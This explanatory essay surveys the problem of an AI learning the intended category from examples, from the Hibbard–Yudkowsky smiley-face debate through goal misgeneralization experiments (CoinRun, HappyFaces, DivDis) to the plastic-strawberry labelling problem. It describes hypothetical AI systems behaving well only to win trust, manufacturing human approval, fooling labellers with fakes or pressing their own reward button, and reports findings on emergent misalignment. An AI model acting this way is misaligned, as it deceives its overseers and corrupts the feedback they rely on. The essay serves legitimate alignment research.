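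In an email on 15 June, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of inconsistently assuming that the system would be intelligent enough to take over the world but not to distinguish a smiley face from a human. He also argued that people agree closely about categories such as "human", and couldn't understand one another if they didn't. He expected that a sufficiently intelligent machine reinforced for agreeing with people would learn to classify as they do. He agreed with Yudkowsky that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize". He thought the newer design more likely to be safe, and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper.

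The argument about agreement is the better of the two, because it depends on what the training reinforces and not on intelligence alone. Its weakness is that the machine decides whose agreement counts. In the 2004 design, agreement comes from whoever the machine currently recognises as human. If it came to count talking dolls as human, the dolls could confirm that they were human. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky imagined tiny molecular speakers chirping approval. Hibbard could reply that the human consensus excludes dolls and speakers from the start, so the machine would never come to count them as human. But the machine has to learn that consensus from examples, which may include nothing like a molecular speaker.

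### Telling two images apart

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) gives a fuller answer to the claim that a superintelligence would not be fooled. It grants that a superintelligence could easily tell a molecular smiley face from a smiling person, but so could a very simple program that checks whether any pixel differs between two digital images. This check requires no understanding of either image.

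To classify a new image as a smile or not, a machine needs a rule about which differences between images matter, and the image doesn't contain that rule. As Yudkowsky puts it, a picture with 65,536 pixels has no extra pixel that marks it as a positive example.

He illustrates this with the army story, which he says may not be true. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorts another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

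Yudkowsky is describing a machine whose category of smiles is drawn wrongly. It correctly identifies a molecular smiley face as a mindless object a few molecules across, but still counts it as a smile. Hibbard's reply would be a good answer if the machine were mistaking the molecular smiley face for a person's face, because better perception would fix that error and a superintelligence would presumably have it.

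### Counting the ways to sort images

To show how little the examples narrow down the intended category, Yudkowsky counts the categories a learner might have to choose from. He uses black-and-white images, in which each pixel has two possible values, so every additional pixel doubles the number of possible images. A category either includes or excludes each image, so every additional possible image doubles the number of possible categories.

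For a smaller example, take an image of two pixels by two. Its 4 pixels allow 2^4 = 16 possible images, and there are 2^16 = 65,536 ways to sort those images into smiles and everything else.

| Size of image | Pixels | Possible images | Ways to sort them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 512 | 2^512, a number with 155 digits |
| 256 × 256 | 65,536 | 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits | 2^(2^65,536) |

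Each label rules out half the remaining ways of sorting the images. In the smallest case, labels for 15 of the 16 images leave two possibilities, which differ only on the last image. At every earlier stage too, exactly half the remaining ways of sorting put any given unlabeled image among the smiles. A learner that treated them all as equally likely would therefore learn nothing about the images it hadn't seen. It would need a label for every possible image, which means 2^65,536 labels for images of 256 by 256 pixels.

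Real learners need far fewer examples because they favour some categories over others before they see any. They may prefer simple rules, for instance, or rules that treat similar images alike. Researchers call this preference an inductive bias. The category a learner acquires depends on both the examples and the bias, so two learners with different biases can learn different categories from the same examples.

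Yudkowsky imagines an AI trained on three smiles, which people label positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, which they label negative. The AI grows into a superintelligence and encounters new things, including another smile, some galaxies and some molecular smiley faces. One category that fits the training examples includes the smiley faces with the smiles, and another excludes them. The AI learns one or the other depending on its bias, but the right one depends on what people want. The examples contain neither piece of information.

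The mathematics is sound, but it proves only that examples alone can't identify the intended category. It doesn't show how often a real learner's bias leads it to a different one, and counting more categories wouldn't show that either. Children learn "smile" from a tiny fraction of the possible images, and they seldom end up with a strange category. Anyone who expects a machine to do worse needs a reason to think its bias will differ from a child's.

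### A boundary that depends on other values

*Magical Categories* argues that where people draw a category's boundary depends on what they want the category for. Hibbard finds it obvious that a molecular smiley face isn't a smile because he is thinking about what he wants an AI to produce. Someone sorting paintings might find it just as obvious that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though the smile is only paint.

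New technology can also raise questions that nobody considered when labelling the examples. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long public dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether switching off her life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case would not affect how anyone labelled the pictures.

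*Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021) makes the connection between categories and values more exact. Suppose someone picks a whole number from 1 to 8 at random and you have to guess it, with a penalty equal to the square of your error. With no information, your best guess is 4.5 and your average penalty is 5.25. If you learn whether the number is odd or even, the average penalty falls only to 5. If you learn instead whether it is in the lower or upper half, the average penalty falls to 1.25. Both facts rule out half the numbers, but the second is far more useful for estimating the number.

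Someone who wants to share that number of sweets equally between two children instead needs to know whether it's even, not whether it's high. Their goal determines which division is useful, and the facts about numbers then determine which ones fall on each side. *Unnatural Categories* stresses that this doesn't justify drawing categories however one likes. People's values determine which features matter and how much, and the best category then depends on how those features occur together in the world.

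This helps to separate Yudkowsky's two examples. In Schiavo's case, people who know all the facts still disagree about which considerations matter, so a learner has no single answer to copy. The molecular smiley face is much easier. Once a learner knows that people want smiles because they want someone to be happy, it can work out that a smiley face with nobody behind it is worthless to them. A sentence could convey this purpose to the learner, but training photographs labeled only "smile" or "not a smile" don't.

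### Perfect recognition and permanent smiles

Yudkowsky argues that even if Hibbard taught an AI exactly which facial expressions he would call smiles, the result would be a disaster. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it would appear to work. Once it was powerful enough, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies of them.

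The AI sorts expressions just as Hibbard would, so it has the category right. But its target, smiles, is only a proxy for the happiness he wanted. Polite smiles could meet that target even if the AI never wired anyone's face.

Yudkowsky thinks the 2004 design fails in the same way. If human agreement determines what counts as happiness, a powerful AI can manufacture the agreement. It might produce a horde of things that resemble programmers, all saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

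Hibbard has a partial defence. By 2005 he wanted machines to value people's long-term satisfaction with their lives, and a person with a wired face would presumably have very little of that. A machine that really valued satisfaction would treat smiles as evidence of it and disregard any smile it had caused by surgery. But in Hibbard's account the machine still gets its values by learning to classify people's expressions of satisfaction, and he doesn't explain what would make it value the satisfaction rather than the expressions. His later work on utility functions defined over an agent's model of its environment is a more direct attempt at this problem.

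### What language models know about smiles

Large language models can discuss what people want from a smile, which no machine could do when this dispute began. They learn to predict text from an enormous body of human writing, and most are then trained further on people's judgements of their answers. Several writers have since argued that these systems undermine *Magical Categories*.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner says that the number of possible categories turned out not to matter. A neural network's structure and training method favour some of the categories that fit its examples over others, and in practice the favoured ones have often been close to what people intended. Turner thinks Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about this inductive bias. Turner also asked a language model about the molecular smiley face, and it gave the answer that people would give.

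*Magical Categories* ridicules the idea of teaching a neural network to play chess by showing it winning and losing sequences of moves, and Turner criticizes this comparison too. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, now uses a neural network trained on board positions. Stockfish also searches through possible moves, which makes it a less clear counterexample, but its network does learn to tell good positions from bad ones, a category nobody has managed to define by hand.

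This is good evidence against expecting trained networks to learn wildly misdrawn categories by default. It doesn't contradict the mathematics, since Yudkowsky himself wrote that learning from labelled examples is almost entirely a matter of inductive bias. But the evidence about what that bias is like has changed. Language models also learn from human writing, which is full of people explaining why they want things, and so provides information about purpose that the labelled photographs lacked.

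In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett uses GPT-4 to make a related argument. He disputes the claim by MIRI's researchers that people would find it hard to specify human values, meaning to produce a function that takes an outcome and returns how good it is. He says explicitly that he isn't claiming they expected AI never to understand those values. An AI that understands human values might still lie or stay silent, so understanding alone doesn't provide such a function. But GPT-4 answers when people ask it, and Barnett judges its answers to be nearly as good as an average person's.

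Barnett finds plenty of signs that MIRI did expect this step to be hard. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett says GPT-4 usually does what he means, not just what he literally asks. He concludes that MIRI should now think alignment is easier than it previously thought, although he accepts that making an AI care about the right things is a separate problem.

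About a year later, Barnett wrote that his careless language had led readers to misunderstand him. He restated his point more simply, saying that many people who wrote about AI safety around 2015 expected a general AI to follow a slightly faulty goal to its logical extreme, but the language models people built usually act on what their users intend.

His argument also suggests a better version of Hibbard's plan, in which designers would replace the smile detector with a language model and ask it how good each outcome is. Given an accurate description, a good model would reject both molecular smiley faces and people with wired faces. Even a perfectly accurate expression detector could not reject the people with wired faces.

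### Knowing the category and pursuing it

Barnett's critics reply that knowing a category is different from pursuing it. Barnett quotes Soares as recalling that people always expected an AI to be able to work out what humans value by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, and that the hard part was making it care. MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett also quotes, gives a human parallel. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but people who learn this still want what they wanted before and don't decide that contraceptives are abhorrent.

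The distinction is correct and fits the permanent smiles very well, but it fits the rest of *Magical Categories* less well. *Magical Categories* says the real problem is communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no training data can fully mark out. If that was the problem in 2008, a machine that can explain why a molecular smiley face is worthless to people is progress on it, whatever the machine's goals are.

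Timing explains part of the disagreement. Any superintelligence could presumably work out what people mean by a smile, but by then it might be too late to change what it pursues. Barnett suspects that MIRI expected machines to understand language only just before they matched general human ability, which would leave no time to use that understanding in setting their goals. He quotes Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, as saying that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would reach the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4 in language so early. If a machine understands people while it is still weak, its designers can try to use that understanding to set its goals, though they may not succeed.

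The answer Turner got from a language model is also weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose training had produced a model whose only goal was high ratings from people. If asked about molecular smiley faces, it would answer that nobody wants them, because people would rate that answer highly. A model that cared about human happiness would give the same answer. Like the sorting test described earlier, the question can reveal a misdrawn category but can't distinguish a model with the right goal from one with a proxy target.

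Turner replies that the ratings-seeking model poorly describes what current training produces. During training, a program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This strengthens whatever processes led to those outputs, but it need not create a desire for the score, and the model may contain nothing that represents the score. Similarly, evolution favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but few people try to have as many children as possible. People want food, company and sex because those wants helped their ancestors reproduce.

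In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might be predicting human morality without caring about it, or might be lying about its motives. But he thinks it more likely that its good behaviour generalises in the natural way, as one would expect of a person who behaved like that.

The rejoinder makes one proxy target less likely, but it doesn't show that the model pursues the right category. Evolution left people wanting things that tended to produce descendants, rather than descendants for their own sake, which is why they use contraceptives. A model that doesn't seek reward could likewise have come to favour answers that sound kind, or conversations that end with the user thanking it. During training, these might be hard to distinguish from concern for the user's happiness. Barnett's comparison with a person has a similar gap. We trust a kind person to stay kind partly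 because of our experience of other people, and a language model acquired its behaviour very differently.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Training an agent would be a more useful experiment than asking more questions about smiley faces, which nearly everyone now expects a good language model to answer correctly. The experimenters would start with a model that already sorts real smiles from look-alikes and train it further as an agent, rewarding it for each smile that a camera counts. At first, the agent could raise the count only by pleasing people. The experimenters would then give it an easy way to raise the count with drawings or masks. This has the same structure as Arbital's untested toy problem, except that the agent could already tell real smiles from look-alikes when this training began.

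If the agent still sorted the images correctly but switched to masks, its knowledge of the category would not have determined what it pursued. If it kept trying to please people, and other agents did the same with other categories and training methods, the results would support Turner and Barnett. Either outcome would be stronger evidence than a single conversation, though much would depend on the design of the reward. An agent that has earned reward thousands of times by telling jokes may tell them out of habit, so the experimenters would also need to check that it adapts when jokes stop working.

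Good behaviour from a weak agent may also be strategic, which makes it hard to interpret. A commenter on *Magical Categories* points out that an AI that wanted as many smiles as possible would gain very little from its programmers' smiles compared with what it could manufacture later, so its main reason to behave well would be to win their trust. Even a one-in-a-million chance of making a trillion smiley faces one day would be worth as much to it as a million smiles now. It might therefore avoid disturbing ways of producing smiles and tell its programmers that it had understood what they really meant. This assumes an AI that plans far ahead for a fixed goal, which is part of what Turner disputes about current systems. Even so, an experiment would be more convincing if the agent had no reason to think its behaviour would affect how much power people gave it later.

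A separate experiment would test Barnett's claim that a language model's judgement is good enough to use as a goal. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better moral judgement than an ordinary person's. But a judge that is reliable enough to give people advice may not be reliable enough when an agent is searching for high ratings. Suppose the judge badly overrates one outcome in a million. Someone who checks a thousand ordinary cases will probably find no errors. An agent that searches ten million outcomes for the highest rating will come across about ten, and it may well choose one. The experimenters should therefore let a capable system search for whatever the judge rates most highly, then ask people who know all the facts whether they would want it.

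## Training examples that fit two categories

Yudkowsky's counting argument and the tank story, which may never have happened, both concern training examples that fit more than one category. Researchers have since chosen such examples on purpose. In their training examples, the intended category always appears with a spurious feature, which predicts the right answer in training but has no reliable connection with it elsewhere. They then separate the two to see which one the system has learned.

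### A coin at the end of every level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing AI agents. The player starts at the far left of a level and tries to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the player, and only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can practise on as many different ones as it needs.

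In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested them on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agents still got past the obstacles to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues consider this potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes.

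The reward was specified correctly, since the agents earned it only by getting the coin. But in training, getting the coin and reaching the end always happened together, so an agent that just ran right earned as much as one that looked for the coin. Running right is also presumably easier to learn than finding a small object.

To check whether the agents were instead heading for the wall, the researchers made it permeable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. The agent's network had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. But the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those values. So the same training had given the actor and the critic different substitutes for the coin.

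This makes the agents' mistake hard to classify. Nobody can ask them to sort cases into "got the coin" and "reached the end". The nearest available evidence is the critic's estimates, which give no sign that it distinguished the two. That is consistent with either an agent that had a proxy target and never formed the intended concept, or one that drew the boundaries of success in the wrong place.

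The researchers found similar failures in other games. They trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. In another game, an agent collected keys to open chests and earned a reward only for the chests. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

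### How much variety is enough

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents ran past it much less often in the tests. Randomising more levels reduced this further. An agent that ran past the coin in a randomised level missed the reward, so the training now favoured going to the coin over going to the end of the level.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could find coins anywhere in it. But in a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until it could appear over quite a large area. There is apparently no general rule for how much variety is enough.

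The designers also have to know what to vary. In CoinRun this is obvious in hindsight, but someone who had never thought about the coin's position could generate a million levels with the coin always at the end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries to automate the choice. Its method selects training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. An agent that runs past a coin has high regret on that level, so the method gives such levels more weight even if they are rare. This made agents in simple grid worlds more robust than training on randomly generated levels did. The method still needs a generator that can produce informative levels and a reward that is correct on those levels.

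### A smile and a written word

Designers sometimes have plenty of new examples but no labels for them. Aligned AI, a company in Oxford, built a set of images called HappyFaces to test what a learner can do in this case. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes the set, in which every image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always have "HAPPY" and other faces always have "SAD". The unlabelled images include all four combinations of expression and word, such as smiling faces with "SAD" written on them.

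A classifier trained only on the labelled images may well learn to read the word. Each word looks much the same wherever it appears, while smiles vary from face to face, so the word is probably easier to learn. Once the classifier can read the word, it makes no errors on the labelled images, so further training would teach it little about expressions.

This preference for simple features can be very strong. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a test in which each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In the training images, every 0 appears with a car and every 1 with a truck. On images that paired digits and vehicles at random, existing methods classified the vehicles no better than chance, as would a classifier that used only the digit.

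Aligned AI points out that the designers in HappyFaces might have wanted a program that extracts text from images, in which case a classifier that responds to the smile has learned the wrong thing. The labelled images fit both purposes equally well, so the benchmark requires two classifiers, one for the word and one for the expression, so that a person can choose between them.

### Two classifiers and one question

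Several classifiers trained in the usual way tend not to differ much, because they rely on the same simple feature. DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains them to differ. It uses one neural network with two or more outputs, or "heads", each acting as a separate classifier.

All the heads must give the right answers on the labelled images. On the unlabelled images, the training penalises any pair of heads if one head's answers help to predict the other's. Another, optional penalty stops a head from giving the same answer to everything. The network learns by reducing the total

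Σ label errors of each head + λ₁ × Σ dependence between each pair of heads + λ₂ × Σ imbalance of each head,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two penalties count.

It might seem simpler to reward the heads for disagreeing. But a head that reads the word and then gives the opposite answer disagrees with an ordinary word-reader every time, although both use only the word. Lee and colleagues instead measure dependence by mutual information, which is the amount that one answer reveals about another. For two heads, it is

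I = Σ p(a, b) × log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))],

summed over the possible pairs of answers a and b. If each answer is equally common, I runs from 0 bits when the answers are independent to 1 bit when either answer settles the other.

HappyFaces calls an unlabelled image "cross type" if its word and expression conflict, and calls the share of such images the mix rate. At a mix rate of 50 per cent, knowing the word tells you nothing about the expression. At 10 per cent, the word still predicts the expression nine times out of ten. With equal numbers of smiling and non-smiling faces, the formula gives these values:

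| Pair of heads | How often they agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the word | 100% | 1 bit |
| One uses the word, the other gives the opposite answer | 0% | 1 bit |
| Word and expression, mix rate 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Word and expression, mix rate 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits |

The desired pair of heads has no penalty at a mix rate of 50 per cent but a substantial one at 10 per cent, so at the lower rate training may push the heads towards a less useful difference. This probably helps explain why, according to Aligned AI, DivDis tends to work best at a mix rate of around 50 per cent.

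Once the heads have diverged, the program finds the unlabelled images on which their predictions differ most and asks a person to label a few. It keeps the head that gets the most of these right. For example, if the person labels a smiling face marked "SAD" as happy, the program keeps the expression classifier. Such a label is more useful than an extra label usually is, because it settles which category the person meant.

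Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of images for telling water birds from land birds. They removed every training image of a water bird on land or a land bird on water, so that the background perfectly predicted the type of bird. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. An ordinary pair of classifiers got 34.8 per cent, or 36.0 per cent when a person's labels were used to choose the better one. DivDis got 82.4 per cent. With 4 labelled images from the new mixture of birds and backgrounds, DivDis also did better than two methods that retrained a classifier on 128.

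DivDis scored lower than a rival method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, getting 55.0 per cent on the hardest group while the rival got 81.1 per cent. But setting the rival's parameters required information about which group each image belonged to. Without that information, the rival's score fell to 40.6 per cent, while DivDis's stayed the same. In this test the spurious feature did not predict the label perfectly, so the rival had some informative labelled examples to learn from.

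### Why not ask whenever the classifier is unsure?

A single classifier could also ask for help whenever it was unsure. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tests a similar setup in CoinRun, where the agent uses a measure of uncertainty to decide when to ask a supervisor. But a classifier that has learned the wrong feature may still be very confident. For example, one that relies on written words could label a smiling face as sad with high confidence if "SAD" is written clearly across it.

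Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, demonstrate this with a simple simulation. Each example has two features, one that determines the label and one that is only correlated with it. The classifier learns a boundary that depends on both, which leaves large regions where it is confident and wrong. If it requests labels only near the boundary, where it is unsure, it will never get labels for the examples that would correct it.

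Their remedy uses facts that often come with data, such as the camera or the country a photograph came from. The program averages the uncertainty over each source and requests labels for images from the sources with the highest averages, instead of for the individual images that seem most uncertain. For example, birds in Spain and Portugal may appear against similar backgrounds, while photographs from Iceland could show something new. This improved accuracy on the hardest groups in their experiments, but it works only if some of the sources differ in the way that matters.

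### Armstrong's concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher at Aligned AI, sees the choice between a smile and a word as part of a broader problem called concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one. The AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of an AI that can recognise a hot dog and then encounters a new combination of sausage and bread.

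On HappyFaces, Aligned AI reported 92.5 per cent accuracy at a mix rate of 10 per cent, and an average of 90.3 per cent over mix rates from 0 to 30 per cent. The baseline is 75 per cent, which mostly random behaviour can achieve. For instance, a word-reader used for both jobs would get every word and half the expressions right. Aligned AI had designed both the test and the method, and had not yet published the method, so these figures are weaker evidence than an outside result would be.

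In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues applied the company's algorithm, ACE, to the problem of the moved coin. They first trained an agent normally, with the coin always at the right. The agent then explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin in random places, and ACE compared what the agent saw there with what it had seen in training. ACE produced two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.

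The researchers tried two ways of using these candidates. A cautious agent pursued the average of both. For the other agent, a person looked at two images, one showing success under each candidate goal, and picked the right one. That agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps, using the chosen goal as its reward. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
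|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Trained normally | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of the two goals | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal a person picked | 71.70% |

The top row matters because an agent often bumps into the coin by accident on its way to the right. Normal training added less than 4 percentage points to that row's figure, perhaps only by teaching the agent to avoid monsters and lava. The agent with the person's answer scored about 16 points above the top row. In some levels it turned back for a coin it had passed, while the normally trained agent kept jumping against the end wall.

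The paper describes CoinRun as solved, but even the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained with real rewards on the new levels, so it's hard to tell how many misses came from a faulty goal and how many from poor play. The paper also claims that its agent used no new information about the reward. That is true of the cautious agent, but a person's choice between two goals is information about the reward, even if it is only one bit. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers can't check from the paper how it found the two candidate goals.

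### What the person and the data must supply

DivDis needs unlabelled examples that fit one candidate category but not another. If the word matched the expression in every unlabelled HappyFaces image, a program couldn't use those images to separate the two. In a medical example from Lee and colleagues, many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it, so a classifier may learn to detect the drain. A hospital can correct this if it has X-rays of patients who haven't yet been treated. But nobody has photographs of molecular smiley faces, and an AI that could make them might be the first to do so. Aligned AI hopes eventually to need only one image in which the categories conflict, or even one that the AI has only predicted.

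At least one head must also learn the intended category. If all the smiling faces in the training data were well lit and marked "HAPPY", one head might learn the lighting and the other the word, and neither would respond to the smile. More heads would help, but nobody can be sure in advance how many are enough.

Finally, the person who answers has to know the right answer. Anyone can see that a face is smiling despite the word "SAD", but telling a joyful smile from a polite one in a photograph is much harder, as the research on the crease around the eyes showed. DivDis could find the photographs on which a joy classifier and a politeness classifier disagree, but the person choosing between the classifiers might have to guess.

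### Spurious features in large models

CoinRun is still a standard example of goal misgeneralization, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain the idea. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that if two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. But neither shows how often this happens in the large models now in use. Those models learn from far more varied data than a CoinRun agent does, so many features that always appear together in a narrow training set should sometimes appear apart in theirs.

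Written words can still mislead models that handle both images and text. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of objects with a misleading word in the picture, much like a smiling face marked "SAD". The words made the tested models considerably less accurate, although those with larger language components were less vulnerable.

*Reading Smiles* (2025) found that such models judged emotions differently depending on whether a person's teeth were visible. GPT-4o, the best of the models it tested, relied heavily on features such as eyebrow position. Eyebrows carry some information about emotion, so relying on them is less clearly an error than reading a caption. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so we can't infer from them how well the newest models do.

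Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, can bring the problem back. In a case known as emergent misalignment, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code, and it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions about ethics and personal advice. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats this as another case of a spurious feature, in which the examples fit both a narrow habit of writing insecure code and some broader disposition, and the model learns both. The paper's method removed all the misaligned answers from a 32-billion-parameter model while keeping 98 per cent of what it had gained on the coding task.

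Developers can sometimes name the feature they don't want the model to learn. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 3 model to judge how positive reviews were, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score. The training prompts included an instruction to rely on that connection. The researchers then removed the instruction and tested the model on data with the connection reversed. The best of the six instructions they tried recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on the misleading data. Instructions that named an irrelevant concept, such as shoe size, worked much less well.

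Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), used training answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. If an instruction during training called for Spanish, the model later used capitals but hardly any Spanish. If the instruction called for capitals, the reverse happened. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for one of the two habits, so training does less to build that habit into the model. As with choosing between two classifiers, someone has to say which feature they want, but here they don't need any examples that separate the two.

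Because people can't name a feature they haven't noticed, *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model read training texts without their labels and suggest patterns that recur but shouldn't matter to the task. For each suggestion, the model writes a short test that a computer can run on any text. Another model later edits texts so that researchers can check whether the pattern changes a classifier's answers.

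Training models on known spurious features can also help them with unknown ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned models on a varied set of misleading images and found that they improved on kinds they hadn't seen. The models became less accurate on ordinary images, though mixing some of those into the training data recovered much of the lost accuracy.

These remedies work less well when people can't judge the answers themselves. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested ways of getting accurate judgements from language models without using correct labels for the task. In one test, political statements could be classified by truth or by political leaning, and the instructions specified which to use. Most methods found the political leaning in both cases, because it was the more prominent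 feature in the model. Combining several predictors, in the hope that at least one had found the truth, helped only partly. In HappyFaces, a person can pick the right classifier by looking at one face, but when predictors disagree on a question that nobody can answer, the disagreement may not help people choose between them.

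## The plastic strawberry: learning a category from human labels

A person choosing between two classifiers can pick the wrong one without noticing. If she mistakes a convincing plastic strawberry for a real one, her label supports the wrong category.

In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky follows such a label back to its causes. The task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of the agent's webcam. During training, one person chooses objects and places them there. A second person, the labeller, watches and presses a button when she sees what looks like a strawberry on the pedestal. Each press marks a positive example, at the end of this chain:

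strawberry farm → strawberry → someone carries it to the pedestal → a strawberry is on the pedestal → the labeller sees it → she believes it is a strawberry → she presses the button

The designers want the agent to value having a strawberry on the pedestal, but they give it a record of button presses. After training, the agent can supply its own objects. It could make a plastic strawberry good enough to fool the labeller, or build a small robot that runs over and presses the button. A third person with an override button might not help, since the agent could learn to fool that person too.

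### Why a later link fits the labels better

Whether an object is a strawberry affects the labeller's button press only through what she sees and believes. Her belief includes any mistake she makes about the object, so it predicts her label better than the object's true category does.

Suppose an agent sees 1,000 trials, and a look-alike fools the labeller in 20 of them. She labels everything else correctly. If the agent uses the category "it is a strawberry" to predict her labels, it will get 20 wrong, or 2 per cent, whereas it will get none wrong if it uses "she believes it is a strawberry".

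One standard way to weigh accuracy against simplicity is to count the bits needed to write down the category and then correct its errors. The category with the shorter total wins. If errors occur at a rate p, an ideal code for the corrections needs on average

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits per label. At 2 per cent this is 0.1414 bits, so correcting "it is a strawberry" over 1,000 trials costs about 141 bits. The category about her belief needs no corrections but takes longer to state, because it has to cover how she judges what she sees. It wins once this extra complexity costs less than 141 bits. At 10,000 trials with the same error rate, it has about 1,414 bits to spend. If the extra complexity costs 500 bits, her belief becomes the better account after about 3,500 trials.

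More careful labelling only delays this. If look-alikes fool her once in 1,000 trials, the corrections take 0.0114 bits per label, and "what she believes is a strawberry" becomes a better explanation of the labels than "strawberry" after about 44,000 trials. If nothing ever fools her, both categories fit perfectly and the learner chooses the simpler one.

The extra description length also depends on what the agent already knows. An agent that has a detailed model of people, perhaps because it needs one for other tasks, can refer to the labeller's belief in very few bits. Yudkowsky therefore worries that the problem could appear late. An agent that understands strawberries but not people may learn the intended category and pass every test, then find that the labeller's beliefs explain its labels better once it understands the labeller.

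The calculation shows which category the labels favour, but it doesn't show which goal a trained agent will have, because training a neural network doesn't literally minimise this number of bits. An agent could also use the labeller's beliefs to predict her labels while still trying to produce strawberries.

### Slips and systematic errors

Some wrong labels have nothing to do with the object. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the labeller slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. Nothing about strawberries or her beliefs explains that label. If she also slips in 10 of the 1,000 trials, the corrections cost:

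| Category | Wrong labels | Bits for corrections |
|---|---|---|
| It is a strawberry | 30 | 194 |
| She believes it is a strawberry | 10 | 81 |
| Something presses the button | 0 | 0 |

The last row assumes the agent can predict the slips, for instance because it knows when there's a banana peel on the control room floor. If the slips are unpredictable, no category can save the 81 bits. But her belief still beats the strawberry by about 114 bits, because it accounts for the look-alikes.

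Designers can reduce random slips by asking more people. If three labellers each slip independently 1 per cent of the time, their majority verdict is wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. A majority vote doesn't correct the error when a plastic strawberry fools all three.

This second sort of error is systematic, meaning that similar cases produce the same mistake. Systematic errors also take few words to describe. If twenty mistakes all involve red plastic of the right shape, one short rule covers them, whereas twenty unrelated mistakes need twenty separate corrections.

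### Why experiments mislead the agent

An agent that is unsure which category its designers meant could put a plastic strawberry on the pedestal and see what label it gets. If the fake fools the labeller, she presses the button, and the result favours "she believes it is a strawberry". To test whether her belief matters at all, the agent could press the button itself while the pedestal is empty. This produces a positive label, which favours "something presses the button".

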